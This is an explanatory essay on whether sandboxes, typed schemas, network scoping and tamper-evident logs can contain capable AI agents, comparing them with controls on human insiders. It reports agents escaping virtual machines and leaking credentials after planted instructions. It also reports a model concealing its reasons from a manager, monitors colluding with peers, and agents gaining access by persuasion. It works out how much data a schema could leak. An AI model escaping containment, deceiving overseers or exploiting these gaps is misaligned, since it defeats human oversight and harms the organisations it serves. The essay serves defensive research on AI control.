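# Whether infrastructure controls can contain highly capable AI agents

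## The controls and the disagreement over them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by using software tools. It can run commands, edit files, query databases and send requests to other systems. Companies that give an agent this access usually limit it, and many of the limits are built into the infrastructure around the model. For example, the agent runs on a machine isolated from the rest of the company, it can contact only certain addresses, and other software checks and records its requests. A structural control is a limit that the infrastructure enforces regardless of the agent's goals or output.

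Security engineers developed many of these controls with human insiders in mind. An insider is a person or system that can use its legitimate access to do harm, such as an employee who copies customer files before resigning. An AI agent with the same access may be faster and more inventive than that employee, and far better at finding software flaws. Whether the controls still work against such an agent is disputed.

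### An agent that maintains software

Suppose a company has an AI agent maintain its software. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by NVIDIA's security testers, describes a similar job, in which an agent reviews a bug report, writes and tests a fix, submits it, and asks a person to look it over. The agent has to read the company's code, run programs, and read bug reports, which anyone can file. A stranger can plant instructions in a report to misdirect the agent, which security engineers call prompt injection. The agent could therefore do damage because an outsider tricked it, because it misread the task, or because it was pursuing some aim of its own, and a structural control works the same way in each case.

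GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers a service that follows this pattern. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), its engineers assume that the agent will try to read and write things it should not, and that it will abuse the channels it legitimately has. They run it in a container inside a virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that separates the programs inside it from the physical host. A container is a lighter partition. Its programs see their own files and network but share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. In its product documentation, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rates the isolation of correctly configured virtual machines as excellent and says that the isolation of containers depends on how they are set up.

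Sealing the machine would be safe, but it would make a maintenance agent useless because the agent couldn't send out its fixes. Three further controls govern what passes in and out.

A **typed schema** is a fixed format that every request must match, with a permitted type or range for each field. In the example, the agent cannot write to the company's code. It can only submit a request with three fields: an operation ("open an issue", "comment" or "propose a change"), a project chosen from a list, and text up to a maximum length. Deleting a project is not one of the permitted operations, so the agent cannot request it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes this kind of interface. The agent works in a read-only environment and declares the operations it wants, and a separate environment has permission to carry them out. Once the agent has finished, GitHub's software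 filters the declared operations, checks their content and removes secrets before it applies anything. The customer can also set a quota, such as three proposed changes per run.

*Faramesh* (2026), a design for a checkpoint between agents and the systems they act on, formally defines the same step. The agent produces a proposal *I*. A deterministic procedure converts it into a standard representation, the canonical action *A* = Canon(*I*), and then computes a digest *h* = *H*(*A*). *H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Only *A* and its digest can be authorised. A persuasive argument added to the agent's request has no effect unless the schema has a field for it.

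**Network scoping** means restricting which systems an agent's machine can exchange data with. The maintenance agent might be able to reach only the company's code host, one library of software components and the service that runs the model. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists this control as mandatory, on the grounds that it prevents an agent from sending data to arbitrary sites "without additional exploits". Much of the later argument is about that qualification. Network scoping also does not control what the agent does at the addresses it may reach. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes an agent's isolation, which determines whether it can reach a resource, from its authority, which determines what it may do there. In the example, the schema sets most of the agent's authority.

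GitHub logs network traffic at the firewall, model requests at a proxy and tool use at a gateway, all outside the agent's container. Anyone with write access to an ordinary log file can edit it. An **append-only ledger** is a record to which entries can be added but not changed or removed without detection. In the *Faramesh* design, each record contains the hash of the one before it, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find any missing or reordered entry. The ledger makes a bad change to the code hard to deny afterwards, but doesn't prevent it.

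The software and hardware that apply these limits form the enforcement layer. In the example, it consists of the virtual machine and the program that runs it, the kernel, the firewall, the schema checker and the logging service. Each control's guarantee holds only while its part of that layer works as its designers intended.

### Asking an agent and stopping it

The company could instead instruct the agent to stay within limits, such as contacting only approved sites and never touching the payroll system. It could also train the model to comply, or have a second model screen the first one's actions. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account by Anthropic's engineers, distinguishes these measures from structural ones. Training and instructions shape what a model tends to do, while the environment determines what it can reach.

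A model's tendency to resist attacks can be strong. On a benchmark of planted instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. When they had 100 attempts and could adapt as they went, they succeeded 5 to 6% of the time, which is the more relevant figure if an attacker can retry freely. In an exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful request that looked like routine work. Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from a legitimate user, so there was nothing unusual for the screening to detect. The engineers concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have helped.

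Human approval is also weaker than it looks. When Anthropic's coding tool asked users to confirm each risky step, they approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, a commentary in the security trade publication SC Media, argues that written policy has a similar weakness, because a rule that an agent is expected to follow does not prevent it from acting.

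Controls range in strength from a polite request to a physical impossibility. georgebuilds proposed a scale for measuring this in March 2026, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*. The taxonomy divides a sandbox (an isolated environment) into seven layers, including the network, the agent's actions and the audit record, and grades the strength of each from 0 to 4. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommended the scale for telling good sandboxes from bad ones. The examples below come from the fuller scoring rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

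| Grade | What enforces the limit | Network | Actions | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing | Open access | Anything the agent's access allows | No log |
| 1, cooperative | A convention that the agent's programs can ignore | Optional proxy settings | A list of forbidden commands | Start and stop of each session |
| 2, software | A separate program, which the operator can reconfigure | A proxy that intercepts all traffic | A policy check on each structured request | Every command and tool call |
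| 3, kernel | The operating system, with no way to loosen the limit mid-session | A kernel filter on addresses | The agent can only declare what it wants | A tamper-evident chain of entries |
| 4, structural | Hardware, or the absence of the thing in question | No network device | No example | No example |

georgebuilds reserves the word "structural" for the top grade. In the wider sense, structural controls begin at grade 2, where the agent's cooperation stops mattering. The fit is loose in places: a tamper-evident ledger earns a 3 although its strength comes from cryptography and has little to do with a kernel.

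One scoring rule, which matters more than the grades themselves, is that no limit enforced inside a virtual machine or container can be stronger than that boundary. An agent that breaks out also gets past every limit enforced inside, while limits applied from outside still apply. Anthropic's engineers count six main isolation mechanisms in one of their desktop products, and only two would still work if the agent gained full control of its virtual machine.

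The scale grades mechanisms by kind, a weakness that bears directly on the dispute because two mechanisms of the same kind can differ enormously in how many flaws their code contains. As TechRadar's columnist conceded, most of the published scores come from reading documentation, with little hands-on testing. A grade of 4 means that an agent would have to defeat a hardware-backed boundary, but it doesn't measure how hard that would be for a particular agent.

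### Four meanings of "hold"

People who argue about whether a control "holds" often mean different things by the word. A control may *prevent* a harmful act, as when the maintenance agent tries to contact an unapproved address and no connection opens. It may *delay* the act, so that a one-minute task takes the agent six hours. It may *reveal* the act to someone who can respond. Or it may *limit the damage*. GitHub's quota of three proposed changes would let a bad change through, but not three hundred. GitHub also keeps passwords and access keys out of the agent's container, so an agent that misbehaves can't steal them from there.

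A control can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. When Anthropic put an agent inside a full virtual machine, this limited the damage the agent could do but made any damage harder to notice, because business customers found that their security tools could no longer monitor activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but says these are no substitute for live monitoring. In a separate case, a user's files reached an outsider even though the sandbox worked as specified. Its network limit was designed only to prevent contact with unapproved systems, and it did so.

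Controls that delay or reveal sabotage also depend on how people respond. If nobody reads a ledger until Monday, it won't reveal Friday's sabotage until then. Because the seven-layer scale mostly grades prevention, TechRadar's columnist found two gaps in it: it has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and it scores the quality of a log but not how quickly a warning reaches a person.

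### The case for relying on boundaries

AI control is the effort to limit the harm a model could do even if it worked against its operators. Alignment is the attempt to make a model's aims match those of the people in charge of it. Google DeepMind published a control plan for its own internal agents in June 2026. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on safety and alignment, asked in an interview with Fortune (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself*), "If the first line of defense—alignment—fails, how can we mitigate harm anyway?" His answer draws heavily on the defences that organisations already use against malicious employees, with changes because AI is "systematically different from humans".

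John "Four" Flynn, the company's vice president of security and privacy, described one such change. Many companies give each employee a fixed set of permissions based on their role. Flynn expects this to stop working for agents, which may fill several roles at once, and wants permissions to depend on the task instead. An agent might have access to a database for one task and lose it minutes later when it starts the next. A monitoring system would compare the agent's behaviour with what is normal for the task and cut the agent off if it deviated. Flynn said that a significant part of the plan was already in place. Monitors had by then analysed about a million coding tasks, and most of what they flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, not hostile intent.

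Neither of them claimed that a boundary would stop every attempt. Their plan lists about 15 measures, and Shah said in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* that "it's always good to have multiple layers of defense". The security company CrowdStrike also layers its controls on the agents it uses to rehearse cyberattacks. Its *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven layers, each designed on the assumption that others may fail. This position still holds if prevention, one of the four meanings, often fails, as long as the remaining layers slow the agent, expose it and cap the harm before it becomes serious.

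Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, go further in likening agents to employees. They call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind and urge the US government to adapt its established measures, such as continuous vetting and monitoring. They argue mostly from the harms, which match because an agent can leak, sabotage or steal as a person can. They say less about whether a defence that works against a person will work against an agent.

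### The objection

The objection consists of three claims about what these controls take for granted. Each could be true without the others.

*Limited creativity.* Whoever writes a schema or a list of approved addresses has to imagine how someone might misuse it, and usually imagines a person. An agent may find a harmful combination of permitted steps that no designer thought of. Anthropic's engineers report that their more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". If the claim is right, it affects typed schemas and network scoping most, because both consist of rules that somebody had to write down.

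*Slow action.* Much security practice assumes that an intruder needs days or weeks, which gives an analyst time to notice and respond. *Managing Malevolent AI Agents*, published by ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, argues that the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it has almost disappeared, and that an organisation should now judge its security by how fast it can revoke access. Faster attacks weaken controls that work by delaying or revealing an intruder. A weekly log review is less effective against a fast agent than a slow one, while a firewall rule works equally well against both.

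*No ability to find zero-days in the enforcement layer.* A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Very few employees could find one in the program that runs a virtual machine. If an agent can, the boundary may fail in all four senses at once, since the agent could then reach whatever else relied on it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier took this view of ordinary virtual machines in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (September 2026). He quoted a tester who had run trials of GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in security work. The model escaped repeatedly, and the tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough".

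Anthropic's experience seems to point the other way. Across its products, the widely used isolation software had held, and the flaws turned up in components the company had built itself. But that record comes mainly from agents doing ordinary work for customers, while the tester was checking whether a specialised model could escape. Both findings can be correct, because widely used software may reliably contain an agent that strays but not one that attacks. Much may also depend on how the sandbox is built. TechRadar's columnist argued that a properly configured one would have changed the course of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

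The strength of the objection depends on which agents it concerns. "Highly capable" here covers the strongest agents of late 2026 and their near successors, including models that a developer has built but not released. Anthropic judged in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release, and it expects models of similar ability to reach the public as defences improve. The term excludes a hypothetical intelligence without limits, since no firewall test could show that such an agent would be contained. An agent can be highly capable without hostile intent. In June 2026, a month before the OpenAI incident, Google DeepMind judged that truly dangerous autonomous agents had not yet arrived.

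## What controls on human insiders assume

To prevent theft, a large company doesn't let the clerk who enters invoices pay them. A colleague makes the payments, a manager approves the large ones, and auditors check the books months later. A clerk caught stealing loses the job and may go to prison. Organisations have built versions of these controls into their computer systems, and some now apply them to AI agents. The controls work partly because most people have limited skill, act slowly, are few in number, want different things from one another and fear punishment. How well they work on an AI agent depends on which of these traits it shares.

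### Five controls and the traits they rely on

Role-based access gives each job a fixed set of permissions, so a clerk can open the invoice system but not the payroll system. Software enforces this limit, so it applies to dishonest clerks as well as honest ones. But it depends on the clerk's skill being limited. To get into payroll, a clerk would have to steal a colleague's password or find a flaw in the software that checks permissions, and very few clerks could find such a flaw. An agent that maintains software finds and fixes flaws as part of its job, so it already has much of the necessary skill. Its operator can't do much about this, because a less skilled agent would also be less useful.

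Separation of duties splits a sensitive process between people so that nobody can complete it alone. If one clerk registers suppliers and another pays them, a clerk who invents a supplier needs an accomplice to get any money out. The control relies on the two clerks having separate interests, so that the second may refuse to help or report the request.

People fairly often get around checks on individuals by colluding. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. About half involved two or more people. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 for a pair and $324,000 for three or more, probably in part because a group can get past checks that would stop an individual. The association asked each examiner for the largest case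 they had handled, so the survey may overstate how common collusion is.

Two agents that run on the same model may not have separate interests. Because their training is identical, whatever leads one to misbehave could lead the other to approve. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in Axios that if a monitoring model protects its peer by not flagging failures, "the entire oversight architecture breaks". Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work, as colleagues do. This restores some independence, though models from different vendors may still share weaknesses.

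Second-person approval requires somebody else to agree before a sensitive step goes ahead, as when programmers review each other's code. It assumes that the two people have separate interests and that the one asking for approval works slowly enough for the other to check. A programmer submits perhaps a few changes a day, and a colleague has time to read them. An agent can submit more than anyone could read with care, and reviewers then approve out of habit, as users of Anthropic's coding tool did. An operator can slow the agent down, as GitHub does with its quota on proposed changes, but this gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

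Audits check after the event whether anyone broke the rules. They can work slowly because most fraud is slow. The frauds in ACFE's survey typically cost the victim about $9,400 a month, so an audit that ends one a few months early prevents a substantial loss. An agent that could do the same damage in an afternoon would finish before the auditors arrived. Audits also rely on there being few suspects. An investigator can follow up on a handful of suspicious employees, but a company may run thousands of copies of an agent. However, the infrastructure can record every command an agent issues, which gives auditors a much more complete record than they have of a clerk's working day.

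Tips exposed 43% of the fraud cases, nearly three times as many as audits or any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Colleagues can notice warning signs in how a person lives and behaves. In 84% of cases the fraudster had shown at least one, most often living beyond their means (39%) or having money problems (29%). An agent has no personal finances, so its human colleagues would have to notice something odd in its work, and they have much less practice at that.

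Dismissal and prosecution remove the offender and are meant to deter others. Employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters in the survey. They referred 54% of cases to the police, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction.

Removal only partly works on agents. An operator can shut one down in seconds, but the other copies of the model keep running. Withdrawing the model would stop them all, but a company with a hundred agents running on it has a strong reason to hesitate, because it would lose all hundred rather than the one worker it loses by firing a programmer. Sharing a model also has an advantage, since a successful repair corrects every copy at once.

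Deterrence transfers badly from human insiders to AI agents, which have no career or liberty to lose. Martin and Mercer point out that it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable. A developer could retrain or delete a misbehaving model, but a model with its own aims might respond to that threat either by behaving well or by hiding its misconduct better. Nobody knows how to measure what such a model would try to avoid, so nobody can choose a penalty that would deter it. Martin and Mercer instead apply deterrence to outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI insider. The defender tries to persuade them that the attempt would fail and become public.

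### How long human insiders go undetected

The usual controls are slow to catch human insiders. ACFE found that the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third ended within six months, but 5% ran for more than five years. The median was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Senior people can overrule the staff who check them, and examiners blamed 19% of cases mainly on someone overriding an existing control. At any level of skill, an agent might therefore be harder to catch with an executive's permissions than with a clerk's.

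Actively checking for fraud seems to help. The median fraud lasted 8 months in organisations that carried out surprise audits and 16 months in those that didn't. The median was also 8 months where employers rotated jobs or made people take holidays, so that someone else temporarily did the fraudster's work, compared with 12 months where they didn't. These are correlations, and an employer that carries out surprise audits is probably more careful in other ways.

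Spies are a harder test because they have more reason to hide and often have professional help. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses public records to study 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences. It was written for a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. The table groups the spies by when they began.

| How long the spying lasted | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
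|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

About half of the most recent group spied for a year or more. Herbig found the decline in long spying careers heartening, and it may reflect better counterintelligence. But some of the decline could be an artifact of the data. A person who began in 2010 and was still spying undetected in 2015 does not appear in the table, so the latest group is missing long careers that would raise its average.

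Neither study could include insiders who were never caught, so the true durations are probably longer, by an unknown amount. Giving agents the same controls as employees would mean relying on controls that usually take months to expose an insider.

### Human and AI insiders compared

Martin used to run the British government's centre for protective security, and Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. They characterize an insider by a betrayal of trust, and observe that this fits an AI system as well as a person. They then compare human and AI insiders trait by trait.

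Some parallels between human and AI insiders are close. Outsiders can manipulate or direct either. Most known human insiders turned against their employer after they joined, while a minority arrived with hostile plans. An AI system could likewise acquire a harmful tendency in training or later in use, for instance because well-meaning developers kept altering its instructions. Employees who change roles often keep their old permissions, which security staff call privilege creep, and an agent could also accumulate access by telling a manager that it can't finish its work without more.

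Intent is less clear-cut. A model may deceive people because its instructions implied that it should, or because deception emerged as a way to reach its goal, and neither requires humanlike intent. This uncertainty matters less for structural controls than for vetting, because a firewall blocks a connection regardless of why it was attempted.

Martin and Mercer think that an AI insider might be harder to detect than a human one. It would work faster and absorb more information, it may have learned from every published insider case, and its behaviour would be unfamiliar to the people watching it. In an earlier commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published in January 2025 by the British defence think tank RUSI, they made the same claim without the "might". The weaker wording suits the evidence, because their examples of AI insiders are few and come largely from experiments.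 In one, a model in a simulated trading firm acted on a secret tip and then concealed its reasons from its manager.

They also list differences that favour the defender. AI systems still have little ability to act on physical objects. A company can quickly run as many tests as it likes on a model before trusting it, whereas a job applicant would refuse that much testing. Test results and the published description of a model could serve as something like a CV. But a model that has learned how insiders avoid detection might do well in tests for the wrong reasons, so this record would need checking too.

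Their most important warning is that personnel security depends on established practices, "many of which have only a limited basis in empirical evidence". They call it immature compared with cyber security, and say that practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs that a person is about to become an insider. The fraud data are consistent with this. Employers had run background checks on 64% of the fraudsters in ACFE's survey before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing wrong. But we can't judge the checks from these figures alone, because the survey doesn't show how many dishonest applicants they kept out.

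Nobody has established how much protection insider-style controls provide against human insiders. Supporters therefore cannot cite a measured success rate and expect agents to match it, and critics who say the controls will fail against agents cannot say how much protection would be lost.

### Skilled and patient adversaries

Many office systems were designed with a fairly weak adversary in mind, but some defenders have planned for much stronger ones. The objection to structural controls assumes that their designers considered only the weaker kind.

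John Walker, a radio operator who handled coded messages for the US Navy, betrayed its secrets for 20 years before he was caught in 1985. Of the 67 spies in the table who began in 1990 or later, 27 were recruited, 16 of them by foreign intelligence services. These services can add to a spy's own skills by supplying training and equipment, and they can wait years for a result.

Punishment doesn't always stop people like this either. Jim Nicholson, an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) who trained its recruits, began selling secrets to Russia in 1994. He failed a routine lie-detector test in October 1995, which led to an investigation and his arrest 13 months later. Herbig recounts that Nicholson then coached his son Nathan from prison to meet Russian officers in several countries, answer their questions about how his father had come under suspicion, and bring back money. Nathan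 collected $47,000 before his arrest in 2009. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had been following Nathan, so surveillance finally worked, long after vetting and imprisonment had failed.

Nuclear security is the clearest case of planning for a strong insider. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on protecting nuclear sites. Its guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) describes an insider who may have expert knowledge of the site, legitimate access to it and authority over other staff. Insiders can choose the weakest target and the best moment. They may work with other insiders or with outsiders, falsify records, and remove material over a long period in amounts too small for instruments to detect. The guide also covers unwitting insiders, whom an adversary exploits without their knowledge, for example through a malicious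 link in an email. An AI agent that follows instructions planted in a bug report is in much the same position.

The IAEA recommends several layers of defence against such people, so that an insider who defeats one still faces others. Operators should limit each person's access, authority and knowledge. They may also use a two-person rule, under which nobody performs certain tasks alone, and carry out unannounced inspections. They should separately assess how well their measures would withstand collusion and slow theft. How strict the measures are depends on what an attacker could do with the target.

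Some insider controls do assume a capable adversary, so the objection that they all assume a weak one is too broad, though it is often put that way. The nuclear model still assumes several human traits. Most insiders are expected to fear exposure, and the guide's non-violent insider will probably give up if identification becomes likely. Slow theft by a patient insider is dangerous, but it also gives the defenders time, and someone has to carry the material out. Nuclear sites also have few enough insiders to interview and watch. Nuclear practice is therefore useful evidence that organisations can plan for skill and patience, but much weaker evidence that they can plan for an adversary that is fast, exists in thousands of copies and has nothing to fear from prosecution.

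### Security from outsiders and from insiders

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher in AI control, distinguishes two kinds of security that companies often discuss as one. The distinction helps explain why people disagree about agents.

Companies defend themselves against outsiders mainly with static, automated rules. Facebook has to assume that some users are hostile. No text entered as a new post should ever give access to a stranger's private messages, and code enforces this. Amazon's cloud service lets customers run whatever programs they like on rented machines, but none of those programs should be able to open another customer's private files. These companies have too many users for staff to review what each one does, so the rules have to hold for any input. Such rules are possible because a user needs only a narrow set of abilities.

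Facebook's own engineers need much more access than its users do. An engineer may have to repair the database that contains private messages, and it is very hard to write a rule that allows every honest repair and blocks every dishonest one. Companies therefore rely on human judgement. A second engineer approves sensitive commands, or a reviewer reads new code before it runs on systems that hold private data. This is practical because there are far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also get few chances to probe the defences, since the company can fire those it catches or have them arrested.

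The two approaches overlap. Security staff investigate unusual activity by outsiders, in case an attacker has broken one of the static rules. Companies also try to reduce how much they have to trust engineers by giving them a menu of safe, predefined commands instead of full control. A typed schema gives an agent the same kind of menu.

Shlegeris argues that agents combine the hard parts of defending against insiders and outsiders. He guesses that an agent doing an engineer's job would need an engineer's broad and detailed access, which static rules can't fully cover. Yet agents could be as numerous as outsiders, so there would not be enough people to review their work. The security staff he talked to at AI companies often expected to treat agents as outsiders, who would work only through small and carefully restricted systems. He thinks the work will make this impractical and that the companies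 are not preparing enough for agents with insider access. He says it is important to find out whether his guess about access is right.

If he is wrong about access, the case for structural controls is much stronger, because the company could use the methods that already protect it from millions of strangers. But if he is right, some of the agent's harmful options will look just like its ordinary work, and no schema or firewall will block them without also blocking that work.

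### How much access a useful agent needs

Few people dispute that agents will be numerous, and critics of Shlegeris's argument concentrate on how much access agents will have. One of their replies is that companies already restrict employees' access even when this slows work. Programmers would finish features faster if they all had full control of the live servers and the customer database, but most software companies refuse them this, partly because a tired junior programmer can do a lot of damage with one wrong command. The same caution could lead companies to split agents into narrow roles. One agent would read the code, write and test changes in an isolated environment, and propose them. A different agent or a person would review the proposals. GitHub's service already resembles this design, which shows that an agent can do at least some paid work without an employee's permissions.

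Agents may also tolerate restrictions that people would not. An employee who had to ask permission for each of a thousand identical steps would soon resign. Employers widen jobs partly to keep people interested and to show them how their work fits into the whole. An agent doesn't get bored, and it can read the documentation for an unfamiliar task in seconds. It could request a few database rows at a time, using each batch before requesting the next, with little delay if software grants the requests.

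Some critics go further and suggest, on intuition, that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit of its agents with no more than 20% of the access. Under their proposal, an agent would report when wider access would help, and a person would decide whether to grant it. This is sensible, but it depends on that person's ability to refuse. As Martin and Mercer describe, an agent could obtain more and more access by explaining persuasively why it needs it.

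The argument against restricting agents' access is economic. When an agent lacks access that its task requires, a person has to step in and becomes a bottleneck. An agent that can complete a whole job may be both cheaper and better, so a company that restricts its agents could fall behind one that doesn't. Dividing work into narrow roles also doesn't create separate interests if the same model fills every role.

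Which side is right probably depends on the job. The critics have the better case for software maintenance, which produces a proposed change that someone can inspect before it takes effect. Open-ended research inside an AI company is much harder to divide, because an agent may not know which data or systems it needs until it has begun. John "Four" Flynn, the Google DeepMind security executive who expects one agent to fill several roles, gives Shlegeris's side some support here. He also told Kahn that organisations may want to use the same agent across many processes.

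Some companies, and some vendors of software for managing agents, simply give an agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. Flynn expects that rule to break down as work becomes more automated, because it will no longer be clear which employee an agent is working for, and proposes task-based permissions instead. Under these, the maintenance agent might be able to read the login code and run its tests while it repairs a login fault, then lose that access when the job closes. If its next job is to write release notes, it can see only the list of recent changes.

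This would deal with privilege creep directly, since permissions would expire by default. It would also limit what a stranger could gain from instructions hidden in a single bug report. The agent could still have broad access over the course of a month, as Shlegeris expects, but it would hold only a small part of that access at any one time.

The arrangement depends on something other than the agent defining the task, because an agent that describes its own task can describe one that requires the access it wants. A person or a ticketing system could assign the task, with a fixed list of permissions for each type, but this works best for routine, foreseen jobs. For other jobs, Flynn relies on monitoring to detect behaviour that is abnormal for the task. The limit on the agent's access then depends on the monitor's judgement, and is structural only to the extent that this judgement is reliable.

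Revoking an agent's access does not remove what it has already read. In Herbig's study, ten people with no current security clearance sold or gave away secrets they remembered from earlier jobs. An operator can wipe an agent's working memory between tasks, which no intelligence service could do to a retired officer. Whether this is practical depends on how much valuable work an agent can do if it starts each task with no memory of the last, which the two sides also dispute.

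## Limiting what an agent can request and reach

Once a company has decided how much access an agent should have, software has to enforce the decision. Typed schemas limit the requests an agent can make, and network scoping limits the systems it can reach. These limits make the agent safer but usually also less useful.

### One request from proposal to action

An AI model can only produce output. A separate program, the harness, turns this output into actions and returns the results to the model (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026). Every action therefore passes through ordinary software, which can block it.

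Suppose the maintenance agent has written a fix for a login fault. It fills in the three fields of its schema with the operation "propose a change", the project "login" and the text of the fix. A parser, a program that reads the request and checks its form, confirms that the operation and project are on the lists of permitted values and that the text isn't too long. It rejects requests with missing or extra fields. It does not assess whether the fix is good.

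A policy check then compares the request with the task's permissions. Today the agent may propose changes only to the login project. The check has to examine the values in a request as well as the operation. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage a company's servers through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. One operation sets how many copies of a program should run. Zero is a valid whole number, but the policy rejects it because it would shut the program down. The policy also lets the agent read logs within its own area, holds a restart of a live program until an engineer approves it, and blocks anything that no rule permits.

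Finally, a separate executor carries out the request. In Podala Narasimha's design, the executor holds the access keys and the agent can't reach them, as in GitHub's service. Kubernetes then checks the request again under its own rules, which still apply if someone uses a stolen key to bypass the first check. The design is a proposal, and Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well it stops attacks.

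When a person has to approve a request, the approval should cover only its exact contents. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used proof-checking software to analyse small models of agents, including two versions of an email assistant. In one version, the user reads and approves a draft reply, but the approval permits the next email whatever it contains. An instruction hidden in an incoming message can then make the assistant use that approval to send private data. In the other version, the approval covers only the reply the user read, so the assistant can send nothing else. This stops the leak to an outsider who sees only the emails, but one who can also time them might still learn whether the private data matched the reply.

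### Least privilege

The usual rule for how much a policy should permit is least privilege, which dates from 1975. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Google DeepMind's Flynn proposes task-based permissions, which apply the rule to one job at a time.

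Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permitted operations usually makes the software refuse something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden operations lets something harmful through, and nobody may notice. Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires the software to check every access to every object. A schema gives little protection if the agent can reach the same database by a route that skips the parser.

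The privileges an agent needs can shrink during a task. Dongol proves that if a monitor withdraws an agent's tools no later than the moment it first reads untrusted text, and never returns them, hidden instructions cannot leak anything through those tools. The proof assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single tool call. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email and then a secret. If it loses the ability to send messages only after reading both, it could already have sent the secret. If it loses the ability between the two, the secret is safe, but the agent could already have leaked private data that was in its memory. Only withdrawing the ability before the agent reads the email protects both, but then the agent can't answer the email.

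### Counting the possible requests

The number of different requests a schema permits is a rough measure of its strictness. If a schema has two fields, one with 8 permitted values and the other with 1,000, the agent can make 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 different requests. Choosing one of them conveys log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

A free-text field can carry much more information. The basic English character set has 95 printable characters, counting the space. A field of 1,000 such characters allows 95¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts, so it can carry 1,000 × log₂ 95 ≈ 6,570 bits.

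| What the agent can send | Possible choices | Information |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| Two fields, with 8 and 1,000 values | 8,000 | 13 bits |
| One click on a screen of 1,920 × 1,080 points | 2.07 million | 21 bits |
| Three two-field requests in a row | 512 billion | 39 bits |
| 1,000 printable characters | A number with 1,978 digits | 6,570 bits |

The number of possible requests affects how thoroughly a company can check the interface. An engineer could have a program list all 8,000 requests and test what each one does, but nobody could do this for the free-text field.

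It also limits how much an agent could leak. A typical strong encryption key has 256 bits. One message of 1,000 characters could hold 25 such keys, whereas an agent using the two-field schema would need at least 20 requests to send one. With a quota of three requests per run, that would take at least seven runs. These figures are upper limits on what the fields can carry, and a message that had to pass for ordinary English would hold less. The agent would also need an accomplice who could see the requests and decode them. However, the timing of requests can carry information that these figures leave out.

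The number of bits doesn't measure harm. A single yes-or-no field that decides whether to delete the customer database is more dangerous than a long comment on a bug report. The screen click in the table is another example. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, points out that the same click command may log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is at that point on the screen. The schema is narrow, but a policy check is of little use when it has only two coordinates to check. A typed field helps most when its values have a fixed meaning, as the names of operations do.

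Nearly all of the capacity in the maintenance agent's schema is in the text field, because program code is text. The schema tightly controls which project the agent can propose to change but hardly limits what the change contains, so the company has to rely on tests and on the person who reviews the proposal to check the contents.

### Separating the plan from untrusted text

A company can also restrict what strangers can tell an agent. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this by dividing the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest short account of the design. The first model, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task before anything reads outside data. The second model, the reader, processes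 untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the planner's program and makes the tool calls.

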